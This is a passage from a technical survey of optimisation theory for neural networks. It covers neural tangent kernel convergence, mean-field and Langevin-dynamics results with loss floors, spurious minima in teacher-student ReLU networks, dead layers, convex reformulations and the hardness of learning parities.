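Here Kᵢⱼ is the inner product of the gradients of the outputs on examples i and j with respect to the weights. It measures how much learning from example j changes the output on example i. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) gave this matrix its name, usually shortened to NTK.

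Let λ_min be the smallest eigenvalue of K. The squared length of the loss gradient is rᵀKr/n², which is at least 2λ_min L/n. If λ_min stays above a positive number λ throughout training, then

L(t) ≤ L(0) exp(−2λt/n),

and the loss goes to zero. The run cannot stop at a poor local minimum or a saddle, because the gradient there would be zero while L was positive.

If we train only the weights into a very wide layer of ReLU neurons, using two inputs of length 1, λ_min depends on the angle between the inputs. If they are at right angles, λ_min is 0.5, and the loss falls a thousandfold in about 14 units of time. If the angle is 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), λ_min is 0.018, and the same reduction can take about 377 units because the network is slow to learn different outputs for such similar inputs. If the inputs are identical and the labels differ, λ_min is zero and no network can fit both.

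With a fixed kernel, the error along each eigenvector of K shrinks at a rate set by the corresponding eigenvalue. If training stops early, the remaining error is therefore mostly along the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues.

### Why width keeps the kernel steady

K depends on the weights, so training could in principle push λ_min to zero, but large width prevents this. Suppose the network's output is the sum of m neurons' contributions divided by √m. Each neuron then has a gradient of order 1/√m and moves a distance of that order before the error vanishes. Together the m neurons change the output by m × (1/√m) × (1/√m), which is of order one. The output can therefore change enough to fit the labels while each neuron hardly moves and K hardly changes.

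Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel stays constant in the limit of infinite width. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, made the argument work at finite width for one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. They assume that no two inputs are parallel, and they train only the first layer. They prove that while the weights are near their initial values, λ_min stays positive, so the error falls to zero quickly enough that the weights stay near those values. The result holds for any bounded labels, including random ones.

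The width in their theorem is of order n⁶, multiplied by factors that grow as λ_min or the allowed probability of failure shrinks. For 1,000 examples, n⁶ alone is 10¹⁸ neurons. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) lists later noiseless results with much smaller widths, of order n^(5/3) for one hidden layer and n² for deep networks. The proofs it lists for SGD on deep networks need widths of order n¹⁷ or n²⁴.

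The drawback is that the weights stay near their initial values, the lazy training that Oberweis and Cayci also relied on. The network fits the data by combining the random features it began with and learns no new ones. Networks in practice do learn features, so most of them probably reach zero loss in a different way from the one these theorems describe.

### The mean-field limit

Dividing the output by m instead of √m means that each neuron has to move a distance of order one to have any effect, so features can change during training. In *Trainability and Accuracy of Artificial Neural Networks*, Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2022) treat the neurons as interacting particles and follow their distribution.

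The squared loss is convex in that distribution, though not in the weights. If a third network takes half of its neurons from each of two others, its output is the average of their outputs, and its loss is at most the average of their losses. Gradient descent moves neurons and does not mix networks in this way, so convexity alone does not prove that training succeeds. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden nevertheless argue that if the network can represent the target function, the distribution descends to the global minimum on a time scale that does not depend on m. At finite width, the trained network's output then differs from the target by an amount of order 1/m.

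Their analysis also covers SGD with fresh examples at every step and a vanishing step size. To keep the error at order 1/m, the batch size must grow as m², so a network with 1,000 neurons would need batches on the order of a million examples. If the batch size grows only as m, the error is of order 1/√m.

These arguments are presented as formal derivations, not complete proofs, and include no estimate of how long training takes. According to Tsipory and colleagues, the general bounds on the difference between a finite network and its infinite-width limit grow exponentially with training time, and most explicit convergence rates need restrictive assumptions about the data. The mean-field limit therefore explains how a network could learn features and still reach L*, but it rarely gives a usable bound on the gap of a particular network.

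### A second law for training

Constant noise breaks the NTK argument as Du and colleagues made it, because the weights keep wandering away from their start. Tsipory and colleagues found a way to control the kernel without keeping the weights nearby. They study Langevin dynamics with weight decay,

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt − (1/β)Λθ dt + √(2/β) dW,

where β is 1/T and the initial weights are Gaussian with covariance Λ⁻¹. The weight decay exactly matches the initial distribution p₀. If the loss were zero everywhere, the noise and the decay would keep redrawing the weights from p₀. With the loss included, the stationary distribution p_∞ is proportional to exp(−βL) p₀.

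The key result, from information theory, is that the distributions of two groups of runs never become easier to tell apart if both groups follow the same random dynamics. A group that starts in the stationary distribution p_∞ stays there, so the KL divergence of any other group's distribution p_t from p_∞ never increases. This is a generalised second law of thermodynamics. When p_∞ is uniform, it reduces to the statement that entropy does not decrease.

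Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, used this law to limit how far training moves the weights' distribution from its start. Since log(p_∞/p₀) is −βL plus a constant, a few lines of algebra give

KL(p_t ‖ p₀) ≤ β(E[L(θ₀)] − E[L(θ_t)]).

The right-hand side contains neither the training time nor the number of weights. Since a KL divergence cannot be negative, the inequality also shows that the average loss never rises above its initial value. The higher the temperature, the closer the distribution must stay to p₀, although any single set of weights may move far from its initial values.

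KL divergence is too weak a measure to control very rare events, so Tsipory and colleagues prove a stronger version with the Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to regions where p_t is much denser than p₀. For any non-negative quantity φ(θ) and any α > 1,

E_t[φ] ≤ (E₀[exp(2(α − 1)βL)])^(1/(2α)) × (E₀[φ^(α/(α−1))])^((α−1)/α),

where E₀ and E_t are averages at the start and at time t. The right-hand side involves only the initial distribution, so the inequality turns facts about random weights into facts about trained ones.

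If the initial loss never exceeds 1 and α = 1 + 1/β, an event with probability δ at initialisation has probability at most eδ^(1/(β+1)) at any later time. With β = 100,000, this bound is about 0.0001 for an event with initial probability e^(−1,000,000). For an event with an initial probability of one in a million, the bound is above 1 and therefore useless. The method works only for events that are extremely unlikely at initialisation.

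A very wide network is unlikely to have a badly conditioned kernel K. Tsipory and colleagues show that the smallest eigenvalue of K is of order m, the network's width, at the start of training, except with probability at most about exp(−cm/(n log n)) for some constant c. During training, the bound on this probability becomes about exp(−c′m/(βn log n)), where c′ is a different constant, so m must be somewhat larger than βn to keep the bound small.

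### The loss floor

Once the kernel is controlled, the rest of the proof compares how fast descent lowers the average loss with how fast noise raises it. In a network with one hidden layer and standard parameterisation, descent lowers the loss at a rate of order mL/n. Standard parameterisation means that the code does not rescale the layers and the initial variances keep signals at a stable size. Noise raises the loss at a rate of 1/β times the sum of the curvatures, and that sum is of order m. The two effects cancel when L is of order n/β, which does not depend on the width m because both rates scale with m in the same way.

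The theorem states that for every time t,

E[L(θ_t)] ≤ (E[L(θ₀)] − L_∞) exp(−cmt/n) + L_∞,

where the floor L_∞ is, up to constants,

n/β + β exp(−cm/(βn log n)).

The constants c again differ, and they depend on how distinct the training inputs are.

The n/β term agrees with the earlier rule that each stiff direction adds T/2 to the loss. When a network fits n examples exactly under squared loss, at most n directions have any curvature, however many weights there are. The quadratic estimate of the floor is therefore at most nT/2, or n/(2β). The bound of Raginsky and colleagues has the number of weights in place of n.

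For 1,000 examples and a floor of 0.01, β must be about 10⁵ and the width about βn, or 10⁸, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100 inputs, such a network has about ten billion weights, and the rule of T/2 per weight would require a temperature near 2 × 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁵. With the logarithms included and c = 1, the network needs about 10¹⁰ neurons to bring the second term of the floor down to 0.01 as well.

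At that width, lowering the temperature tenfold should lower the actual loss floor, but it raises the bound from 0.02 to about 200,000. A colder distribution can concentrate more, so the second law constrains the kernel less tightly. The larger bound reflects a limitation of the proof and is no reason to expect worse training.

For deeper networks the floor is of order n²/β, so the same example needs β near 10⁸ and a width near 10¹¹ in every layer.

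The decay rate does not depend on the temperature T, whereas the rate in Raginsky and colleagues' theorem becomes exponentially slow as T falls. The rates differ because their theorem allows for barriers, which a well-conditioned kernel rules out. Extra width does not reduce the number of steps a computer must take. The factor m/n in the exponent speeds up the decay as the width m grows, but the curvature also grows with m, so each step must be about 1/m as long.

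### Too hot to fit random labels

The condition that β be at least of order n may look like another weakness of the proof, but Tsipory and colleagues argue that no theorem covering arbitrary labels can avoid it. Their argument starts from a bound that Harel and colleagues derive from the second law. With probability 1 − δ over the choice of data, the average test error of a Langevin run exceeds its average training error by at most

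√((βE[L(θ₀)] + log(1/δ))/(2n))

at any time. Suppose a million examples have random labels from two classes. No network can do better than 50 per cent error on new examples. If the average initial loss is 1 and β is 10,000, the bound on the difference is about 0.07, so the average training error must be at least about 43 per cent. To fit all the labels, β would have to be at least about 500,000.

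This result is a rare lower bound on the gap. A wide enough network can fit these labels, so L* is zero, but at this temperature the loss stays well above zero however long training runs. *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (2025) tightens the bound by also using the run's progress towards the Gibbs distribution, which Harel and colleagues leave out. Under the tighter bound, the training error on random labels must be even closer to 50 per cent.

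For label noise of variance 1, this threshold is of the same order as the Bayesian posterior's temperature, T = 1/n, so a run much hotter than the posterior cannot memorise arbitrary labels. The argument does not apply to labels that follow a pattern, and a hotter run might well fit those.

### Turning the noise off

Tsipory and colleagues prove that networks with one hidden layer can be trained with Langevin noise for a suitable time, then without noise by following the gradient, to reach zero loss with high probability. In standard parameterisation, β of order n and a width of order n² are enough, up to logarithmic factors, if the number of inputs is much smaller than √n. They expect the result to extend to deep networks but have not proved it.

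The table compares the widths for 1,000 examples. It ignores constants, logarithms and all dependence on the inputs.

| Result | Width | Width for n = 1,000 | Training loss reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, one hidden layer, no noise | n⁶ | 10¹⁸ | 0 |
| Later proofs, one hidden layer, no noise | n^(5/3) | 10⁵ | 0 |
| Later proofs, deep, no noise | n² | 10⁶ | 0 |
| Tsipory and colleagues, one hidden layer, constant noise | βn | 10⁸ | 0.01 |
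| Tsipory and colleagues, deep, constant noise | βn | 10¹¹ | 0.01 |
| Tsipory and colleagues, one hidden layer, noise then none | n² | 10⁶ | 0, with high probability |

Gradient descent without noise already has a guarantee at a smaller width than the one in the last row. The two-stage result therefore shows that an initial noisy phase does no lasting harm to a very wide network, but not that noise causes the network to reach zero loss.

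### The experiment, and whether features move

To check the theory, Tsipory and colleagues trained a network with 160,000 hidden neurons and about 12 million weights on ten 64-pixel images of handwritten digits. They chose this size to satisfy the theorem's width condition up to constants. They ran the dynamics with β equal to 10n, 50n and 100n, and without noise (β = ∞), using five random seeds for each.

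The training loss levelled off at values proportional to 1/β, as the theorem predicts. The smallest eigenvalue of a closely related matrix, built from the hidden neurons' outputs, stayed well above zero throughout. With noise, the gradients of the outputs turned substantially away from their initial direction, which would not happen in lazy training.

This last observation is weak evidence of feature learning, because the noise and weight decay would redraw the weights even without data. At the experiment's settings, weight decay alone erases the influence of the output weights' starting values after about 60 steps when β = 10n, and about 600 when β = 100n. Tsipory and colleagues also trained a linearised copy of the network with the same noise. The two sets of weights pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine distance of around 10⁻⁶, so most of the movement probably came from the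 shared noise and decay. At high enough noise, however, the real network reached a lower loss than its linearised copy, so the linear approximation did not fully describe the network's training.

The proof also fails in the mean-field setting, where features are known to change during training. It would need β to be at least of order nm and m to be at least of order βn. Together these conditions require m to exceed n²m, which is impossible. Tsipory and colleagues suggest that the proof fails because their method preserves good properties of the initial weights, whereas mean-field training has to create new features that depend on the labels.

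### What changes with SGD

The theorem assumes noise that is equally strong in every direction and never fades. This added noise causes the n/β floor. An interpolating network trained with SGD need not have this floor, because SGD's noise vanishes at the minimum. The theorem also assumes continuous time, squared loss and smooth activations, which must be bounded in the last hidden layer, as tanh is. It therefore doesn't cover ReLU networks or classifiers trained with cross-entropy.

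Lugosi and Nualart (2024), in *Convergence of continuous-time stochastic gradient descent*, study noise closer to SGD's, using the earlier stochastic differential equation with a batch size of one and the full noise covariance C. L is now the population loss, whose minimum they assume to be zero. Let A be the smallest value of ‖∇L‖²/L near the starting point, and let G be the largest value there of tr(CH)/(2L), where H is the Hessian. A takes the place of the kernel's smallest eigenvalue, and G measures how quickly the noise raises the loss. The run converges to a global minimum with positive probability if A exceeds ηG, the noise is weak enough, and the starting loss is low enough. When it converges, its distance from that minimum shrinks roughly as exp(−(A − ηG)t/2).

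In the earlier case of two training examples with curvatures 0.5 and 1.5 and a shared minimum at zero, A is 2 and G is 0.25. At η = 0.1, the average loss therefore falls at a rate of 1.975 per unit of time, or 18 per cent per step, close to the 19 per cent of discrete SGD. The theorem's conditions hold for every η up to 2, but discrete SGD is unstable above 1.6, so the continuous-time result can fail to show an instability caused by large steps.

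Lugosi and Nualart verify the conditions for neural networks with linear layers and very unusual initial weights. The first layer starts at zero, the other weights are positive, and the output weights are large. Tsipory and colleagues describe a version for some nonlinear activations, with similarly restricted initial weights.

Lugosi and Nualart speculate that in many cases SGD would converge from any starting point, because its noise stays active wherever the loss is positive and should eventually bring the run close to a global minimum. They have not proved this, and their argument does not bound the time it would take. If the run first has to leave a poor valley, that time could grow exponentially in 1/η, as in the escape law of Mori and colleagues.

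## Small ReLU networks whose global minimum is known

The convergence theorems for very wide networks are of little use for small ones, where L* is usually unknown. One solution is to generate the training data with another network, called the teacher. The network being trained, called the student, learns to match the teacher's outputs on random inputs. If the student has at least as many neurons as the teacher, it can copy the teacher exactly, so L* is zero and the student's loss is its gap from the global minimum.

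### How often training gets stuck

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied a teacher with M ReLU neurons and a student with K. Each network adds up the outputs of its neurons, so the population loss is

L = ½ E[(Σ max(0, wₖ·x) − Σ max(0, vₘ·x))²],

where wₖ are the student's weight vectors and vₘ the teacher's. The inputs x are standard Gaussian, and the teacher's weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

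They proved that this loss has local minima above zero whenever M and K are equal and between 6 and 20. No formula for these minima was available, so they ran gradient descent on a computer until the gradient had almost vanished at a positive loss. They then used exact arithmetic to bound the gradient, the smallest curvature and the rate at which the curvature could change nearby. These bounds imply that the loss is higher everywhere on a small sphere around the point than at the point itself, so a local minimum lies inside the sphere. For six neurons, the minimum is within about 10⁻⁷ of the point and has a loss of at least 0.025. The result also holds for nearly all randomly drawn teachers when the inputs have enough dimensions.

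They ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each pair of sizes to see how often training ends at such minima. They used exact gradients, so there was no minibatch noise.

| Teacher neurons M | Stuck runs, K = M | Average loss when stuck, K = M | Stuck runs, K = M + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0.025 | none |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.022 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 0.024 | 10.1% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 0.031 | 49.1% |

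With two or more extra neurons, no runs got stuck, although the largest student had only 20 neurons.

The gaps are small compared with the variation in the teacher's output. Always predicting the teacher's average output would give a loss of about 0.17M. The loss at the bad minimum is about 2.5 per cent of this for six neurons and about 1 per cent for 20. Only about 5 per cent of runs with 20 neurons reached the global minimum, but in 60 independent runs there would be about a 95 per cent chance that at least one did.

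### Neurons that point the wrong way

At the bad minimum for six neurons, five of the student's neurons each nearly match a different teacher neuron. The sixth points away from the remaining teacher neuron, with a weight of −0.60 along that neuron's direction instead of 1. The other five compensate by each having a weight of 0.31 along the same direction.

This works because of the shape of the ReLU function, which we can write as

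max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2.

The linear halves of the neurons add up to a function that depends only on the sum of the weight vectors. The teacher's weight vectors sum to 1 in every coordinate, and the student's come close, summing to 0.94 in the first coordinate and 1.01 in the others. This mismatch accounts for only about 0.0005 of the loss of 0.025. A reversed neuron is still useful because its absolute-value half is the same for w and −w, and the other neurons compensate for its linear half.

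Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, found families of these minima in larger networks. With Gaussian inputs, the loss depends on the student's weights only through their inner products with each other and with the teacher's weights. They also assumed that all the reversed neurons behave alike, as do all the correctly aligned ones. For M = K, finding a minimum then means solving 11 equations, however many dimensions the inputs have.

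The solutions fall into families by the number of reversed neurons, and each family has its own loss. When Huang and colleagues ran gradient descent from 10,000 random starts, the final losses clustered around the predicted values. With 17 neurons in each network, 13 per cent of runs reached the global minimum. Another 28 per cent ended with one reversed neuron, 29 per cent with two, 19 per cent with three and 8 per cent with four.

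Reversed neurons also appeared with leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs. They did not appear in a few runs with the S-shaped error function. These runs support the explanation above, because changing the sign of the error function's input only changes the sign of its output, so the function has no absolute-value half.

### A student with more neurons than its teacher

In the same experiment, one extra neuron raised the share of runs that reached the global minimum from 13 to 59 per cent. With two extra neurons, Huang and colleagues report 99.6 per cent in one table and 77.5 per cent in another, for what appears to be the same setting. The higher figure fits better with Safran and Shamir's finding that no runs with two extra neurons got stuck.

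The extra neuron can turn a bad minimum into a saddle. If we split one neuron of a student stuck at such a minimum into two with the same combined output, the loss is unchanged, but moving the two in different directions can lower it. Huang and colleagues cite a 2021 proof of this by Safran, Yehudai and Shamir. In their own test, Huang and colleagues slightly disturbed the weights at a bad minimum. A student of the teacher's size returned to the minimum, while a larger one escaped.

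Adding one neuron does not remove every bad minimum. No run ended with exactly one reversed neuron, but 11 per cent ended with three and 9 per cent with four. Huang and colleagues found that these minima have a new structure, which splitting a neuron in a smaller student cannot produce. Proving that the old minima disappear therefore does not prove that the larger student has no bad minima.

These results also apply to SGD when it uses a new example at every step and the learning rate goes to zero as the number of input dimensions grows. Huang and colleagues show that SGD then follows the same path as gradient descent without noise. At larger learning rates, gradient noise might free a stuck run. The smallest curvature at the six-neuron minimum is only 0.005, so the loss there is nearly flat in at least one direction. Neither paper measured how often noise frees a stuck run.

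### A gap that comes from normalising the weights

Huang and colleagues also fixed the length of every student weight vector at 1, the same as the teacher's. With 19 student neurons and 17 teacher neurons, the lowest loss they found was about 0.355, more than ten times the typical loss at Safran and Shamir's bad minima.

The normalisation causes this gap by preventing the two extra neurons from shrinking to zero. A ReLU neuron with weights of length 1 has an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, whatever its direction. The two extra neurons therefore raise the nineteen-neuron student's average output about 0.80 above the teacher's. The average squared error is at least the square of this difference, so the loss is at least 0.80²/2, or about 0.32, for every possible student.

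The global minimum under this constraint is therefore between 0.32 and 0.355, and the best run's loss was at most 0.037 above it. About 48 per cent of runs ended with a loss between 0.365 and 0.370, only slightly worse than the best run.

Huang and colleagues imposed a stricter constraint, requiring the student's weight vectors to have length 1 and to be at right angles to each other, with 17 neurons in both networks. After 20 million steps, the losses were between about 0.18 and 0.30, most often near 0.22. The teacher satisfies the constraint, so L* is still zero and the gap here comes from training. They suggest that neurons normally need to overlap for a while as each comes to match a particular teacher neuron, and the constraint forbids this.

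### Deep networks with a dead layer

Training can fail much more badly in a very deep, narrow network. *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Do, Jentzen and Riekert, 2025) proves that for any fully connected ReLU network with at least one hidden layer, with positive probability the population loss stays above L* at every step and does not approach it. This probability tends to one if the depth grows fast enough compared with the width. The result covers SGD, Adam and many other common methods, with any learning rates and batch sizes.

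The proof relies on dead neurons, which output zero for every input. If every neuron in a layer is dead, the next layer receives only zeros, so the network's output is a constant. The gradient is zero for all weights in the dead layer and the layers before it. SGD and Adam therefore never change those weights, and the layer stays dead. Training can only adjust the later layers, which changes the constant.

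Depth matters because every layer is another chance for this to happen. From the second hidden layer onwards, a layer's inputs are ReLU outputs, so they are never negative. If all the layer's weights and biases start out negative, all its neurons are dead. A layer of width l with l inputs has l(l + 1) weights and biases, so with normal initial values centred on zero, this has probability

2^(−l(l+1)).

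At width 2 the probability is 1/64, so about 190 layers make a dead layer 95 per cent likely. At width 3 it takes about 12,000 layers, and at width 10 about 4 × 10³³. The theorem's general condition has the same form and requires depth to grow faster than (1/p)^(l(l+1)) for arbitrarily small p. The condition holds when width is fixed and depth grows without limit.

A layer can also be dead without having only negative weights, so those depths are more than necessary. But dead layers are not a realistic problem in wide networks. For any single input, each neuron is off with probability 1/2, so a whole layer of l neurons is off with probability 2^(−l). A dead layer must be off for every input, which is even less likely. In a network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, the probability of starting with a dead layer is below 10⁻²⁸.

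The theorem assumes that:

- the inputs are bounded;
- the best prediction depends on the input, since otherwise a constant output would be optimal;
- the initial weights and biases are normally distributed, although Do and colleagues also prove versions for other distributions;
- the activation function is never negative and is flat below some value, as ReLU is.

It also applies only to plain fully connected networks. In a network with shortcut connections, information could pass around a dead layer.

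The theorem proves only that the gap is positive, but we can estimate its size from the mechanism, because a network with a dead layer can do no better than the best constant prediction. For a teacher with six neurons, the loss of that prediction would be about 1.02, around 40 times the loss at Safran and Shamir's bad minimum.

### Computing the global minimum exactly

For networks with one hidden layer, we can sometimes calculate L* on an ordinary data set, without a teacher. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, turned the training of such a network into a convex problem, which has no local minima above the global one. They minimise the squared error plus weight decay,

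½ Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + (γ/2) Σ (‖uⱼ‖² + αⱼ²),

where uⱼ are the weights into neuron j, αⱼ is its output weight and γ sets the strength of the weight decay.

The original problem is not convex because the ReLU switches on and off and because α multiplies u. Both difficulties disappear when we group neurons by the training examples on which they are active. Among neurons with the same activation pattern, the output depends linearly on the product v = αu. Many choices of α and u give the same v, and the smallest weight decay penalty among them is γ‖v‖. The convex problem therefore has two vectors for each possible pattern, one for positive output weights and one for negative. It penalises their lengths and requires each vector to match its pattern. Its minimum equals that of the original problem if the network has enough neurons, and n + 1 is always enough for n training examples.

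In a small example, the network has no biases, γ is 0.1, and there are two training examples: input 1 with target 1, and input −1 with target 2. A neuron with positive u is active only on the first example, and one with negative u only on the second, so we can solve for the two outputs separately. The best outputs are 0.9 and 1.9, and the minimum is 0.095 + 0.195 = 0.29.

Suppose a two-neuron network starts training with all its weights positive. Neither neuron is active on the second example, so gradient descent with small steps never learns it. The loss ends at 2.095, which is 1.805 above the global minimum. One neuron that starts with negative u and positive α would be enough to learn the second example. Each randomly initialised neuron has a 1 in 4 chance of starting that way, so the chance that none does is (3/4)^m for m neurons. That chance is 56 per cent for two neurons, 10 per cent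 for eight, and less than one in a million for 50.

Pilanci and Ergen's method also gives a lower bound on L*, even without a full solution. Choose a number zᵢ for each training example such that Σ zᵢ max(0, u·xᵢ) stays between −γ and γ for every u of length 1. Then

L* ≥ ½ Σ yᵢ² − ½ Σ (yᵢ − zᵢ)².

In the example, setting both numbers to 0.1 gives exactly 0.29. Such a bound can put a much tighter limit on an SGD run's gap than the usual lower bound of zero.

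The difficulty is the number of patterns. If the inputs span r dimensions, there are at most 2 Σ C(n − 1, k) patterns, where k runs from 0 to r − 1 and C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. For n = 1,000 examples, this is about a million when r = 3 but about 5 × 10²¹ when r = 10. Computing time is polynomial in n for fixed r and exponential in r. Pilanci and Ergen note that no method can avoid this exponential growth unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Checking a lower bound can be just as hard, because the condition on the zᵢ must hold for every pattern.

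### How SGD compares

Pilanci and Ergen first compared their method with SGD on five data points in one dimension, with networks of 8, 15 and 50 neurons and ten SGD runs per size. SGD got stuck above the global minimum in small networks, and more runs reached it as the width increased. Six neurons are enough to reach the global minimum on this data, so even the 8-neuron network was large enough and the gap came from training. On 50 points in two dimensions, with 50 neurons, most SGD runs ended slightly above the minimum.

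They also tested a small subset of CIFAR-10, with 106 images and 100 input dimensions. The bound on the number of patterns there is about 8 × 10³¹, so they used only a sample. The best version used some random patterns and some from the SGD-trained network, and it reached a lower loss than SGD. This is weaker evidence of a gap, because SGD trained only 12 neurons and the convex solution may have used more. In another experiment, with a linear convolutional network, all five SGD runs reached the global minimum.

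Sampling the patterns can only overestimate L*, because it leaves out some possible networks. *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* (Kim and Pilanci, 2024) instead studies a relaxation that drops the requirement that each vector match its pattern. The relaxation can only underestimate L*, because it allows solutions that no ReLU network can produce. For random training data, Kim and Pilanci show that L* is at most a constant times √(log n) times the relaxed minimum, where n is the number of training examples. The factor √(log n) grows very slowly and is about 3.7 for a million examples, but the bound still allows L* to be several times the relaxed minimum.

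### Why wide networks can still reach the global minimum

These failures do not contradict the convergence theorems for wide networks, which bound the loss on n training examples and need a width that grows faster than n. Safran and Shamir, like Huang and colleagues, use the population loss, which corresponds to infinitely many examples, so no finite student meets that condition. The student's output weights are also fixed, but this does not cause the bad minima. When Huang and colleagues trained the output weights too, the share of successful runs with 17 neurons in each network was still 13 per cent.

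The theorem of Do and colleagues concerns networks that get deeper while staying narrow relative to their depth. A dead layer is extremely unlikely under the wide-network theorems, because they keep the depth fixed and increase the width.

Do and colleagues also cite theorems in which SGD becomes almost certain to miss L* as the width grows. These results are consistent with the wide-network theorems because they essentially assume that no network can represent the target exactly. A very wide layer will probably contain a few dead neurons, and when the fit is imperfect, each one can make it slightly worse, though the resulting gap could be tiny. In the wide-network theorems, the network can fit all n examples with many neurons to spare, so losing a few doesn't prevent it from reaching zero loss.

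The clearest training failures in Pilanci and Ergen's experiments occurred in networks too narrow for the theorems to apply. Their loss also includes weight decay, which is absent from Du and colleagues' theorem. In the two-example problem, a network that fits both targets exactly still has a weight penalty of at least 0.3, so its loss is at least 0.01 above the global minimum of 0.29.

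## Parity: no bad local minima, yet no quick way to the optimum

Training can fail on the parity problem even without the bad local minima and dead neurons that made the small ReLU networks fail. Each input is a string of n bits. Its label is 1 if a certain subset of the bits contains an even number of ones, and −1 if it contains an odd number. If the subset is the first and third bits, for example, the input 1011 has the label 1. The network must learn from examples which of the 2ⁿ possible subsets determines the labels.

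A small network can represent any parity exactly. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, build one with a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons that all receive s, the number of ones in the subset. For each even number k, three neurons combine into

max(0, s − k + ½) − 2 max(0, s − k) + max(0, s − k − ½),

which is ½ when s = k and zero at every other whole number. Adding these up for all even k from 0 to n, multiplying by 4 and subtracting 1 gives the label. For n = 30 this takes 48 neurons, and L* is zero.

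The subset is also easy to find directly from the examples. Each example is a linear equation modulo 2, and 40 random examples are enough to solve for all 30 unknowns with probability above 99.9 per cent.

### Gradients that hardly depend on the subset

Let h(x) be the label and f(x) the network's output, with loss ½(h − f)². The gradient of the population loss is

E[f∇f] − E[h∇f],

and only the second term depends on the subset. Any two different parities are uncorrelated, because flipping a bit that belongs to only one of the subsets changes the sign of their product. The 2ⁿ parities therefore behave like perpendicular axes, and the squares of any function's correlations with all of them add up to at most the function's own mean square.

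Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply this to each component of ∇f. At any fixed weights, the variance of the gradient across the possible subsets is at most G²/2ⁿ, where G² is the average squared length of ∇f. For n = 30, 2⁻ⁿ is about 10⁻⁹, so the part of the gradient that depends on the subset is typically about 1/33,000 of G. The bound holds for every architecture, so a wider or deeper network has the same problem.

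The same argument applies to the loss. A network that outputs zero for every input has a loss of 0.5. For any other function chosen without knowledge of the subset, even the best rescaling of its output lowers the loss by only 2⁻ⁿ/2 on average. The gap therefore stays at almost exactly 0.5 until training picks up some information about the subset.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained ReLU networks with 10n hidden neurons, using the hinge loss, to which the same bound on the gradient applies. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as n grew, and at around n = 30 the networks did no better than guessing. This fits the theory, but because training stopped after a fixed number of steps, we can't tell how long it would take to succeed.

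### Learning from averages

Michael Kearns had already proved in the 1990s that parities are hard to learn for statistical-query algorithms, a broad class of algorithms that never see individual examples. Such an algorithm chooses a function Φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and receives the average of Φ over the data, accurate to within a tolerance τ. Gradient descent on the population loss is a statistical-query algorithm if its gradients are bounded and slightly inaccurate, with each weight's gradient counting as one query.

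Since y is either 1 or −1, we can write any query as Φ(x, y) = a(x) + y b(x). The average of a(x) is the same for every subset, while the average of y b(x) is the correlation between b and the target. At most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation above τ with b. For all the others, the average of a(x) is an acceptable reply, so each query rules out at most 1/τ² subsets. Finding the right subset therefore takes on the order of τ²2ⁿ queries.

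For n = 100 and τ = 0.001, the bound is about 10²⁴ queries. For n = 30 it is only about 1,000, and a single gradient of a network with 300 hidden neurons already uses about 9,600 queries, one for each weight. The bound is strong evidence that the difficulty grows exponentially with n, but it cannot by itself explain the failure at n = 30.

It is also a worst-case bound, showing that every such algorithm fails on some parity but not that any particular parity, such as the parity of all n bits, is hard. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, prove that for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, perturbed gradient descent fails to learn anything meaningful about any fixed parity above some minimal size.

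### Precision and batch size

SGD uses the gradients of individual examples, which can contain more information than an average. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) studies SGD that averages clipped gradients over a batch of b examples and rounds each entry to a multiple of ρ. If b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², and the network's size and the number of steps grow only polynomially with n, SGD is no more powerful than a statistical-query algorithm, so parities are hard for it too. If b is below 1/(8ρ), SGD on a suitable network can simulate any learning algorithm that uses examples, including one that solves linear equations. Its power between these limits is unknown.

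With gradients rounded to about 0.001 and n = 30, the hardness result applies only to batches well above 3.6 million examples. With ρ = 2⁻²⁴, roughly the precision of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, it applies only to batches well above 10¹⁵, and SGD can imitate any learner at every batch size up to 2 million. The result therefore does not rule out learning parity at the batch sizes people use.

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that SGD with small enough batches can learn parities in polynomial time, but this requires a carefully chosen initialisation, which does not depend on the subset. An ordinary network with random initial weights has no built-in way to store examples and solve equations, so it has to rely on the average gradient. The noise in a minibatch gradient is around G/√b, while the useful signal is around G/2^(n/2). At n = 30, the gradient must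 be averaged over about a billion examples at the same weights before the signal matches the noise.

### Deep linear networks

The arguments about gradients do not show what the loss surface looks like where training stalls. Training can be just as slow without a bad local minimum there. Deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one weight matrix after another, are the simplest example. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved in 1989 that with two layers and squared error, every local minimum is global, and Kawaguchi's theorem extends this result to any depth.

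Take N layers with a single weight each and the loss ½(1 − w₁w₂…w_N)². If all the weights start at the same value w, gradient descent in continuous time follows

dw/dt = w^(N−1) (1 − w^N).

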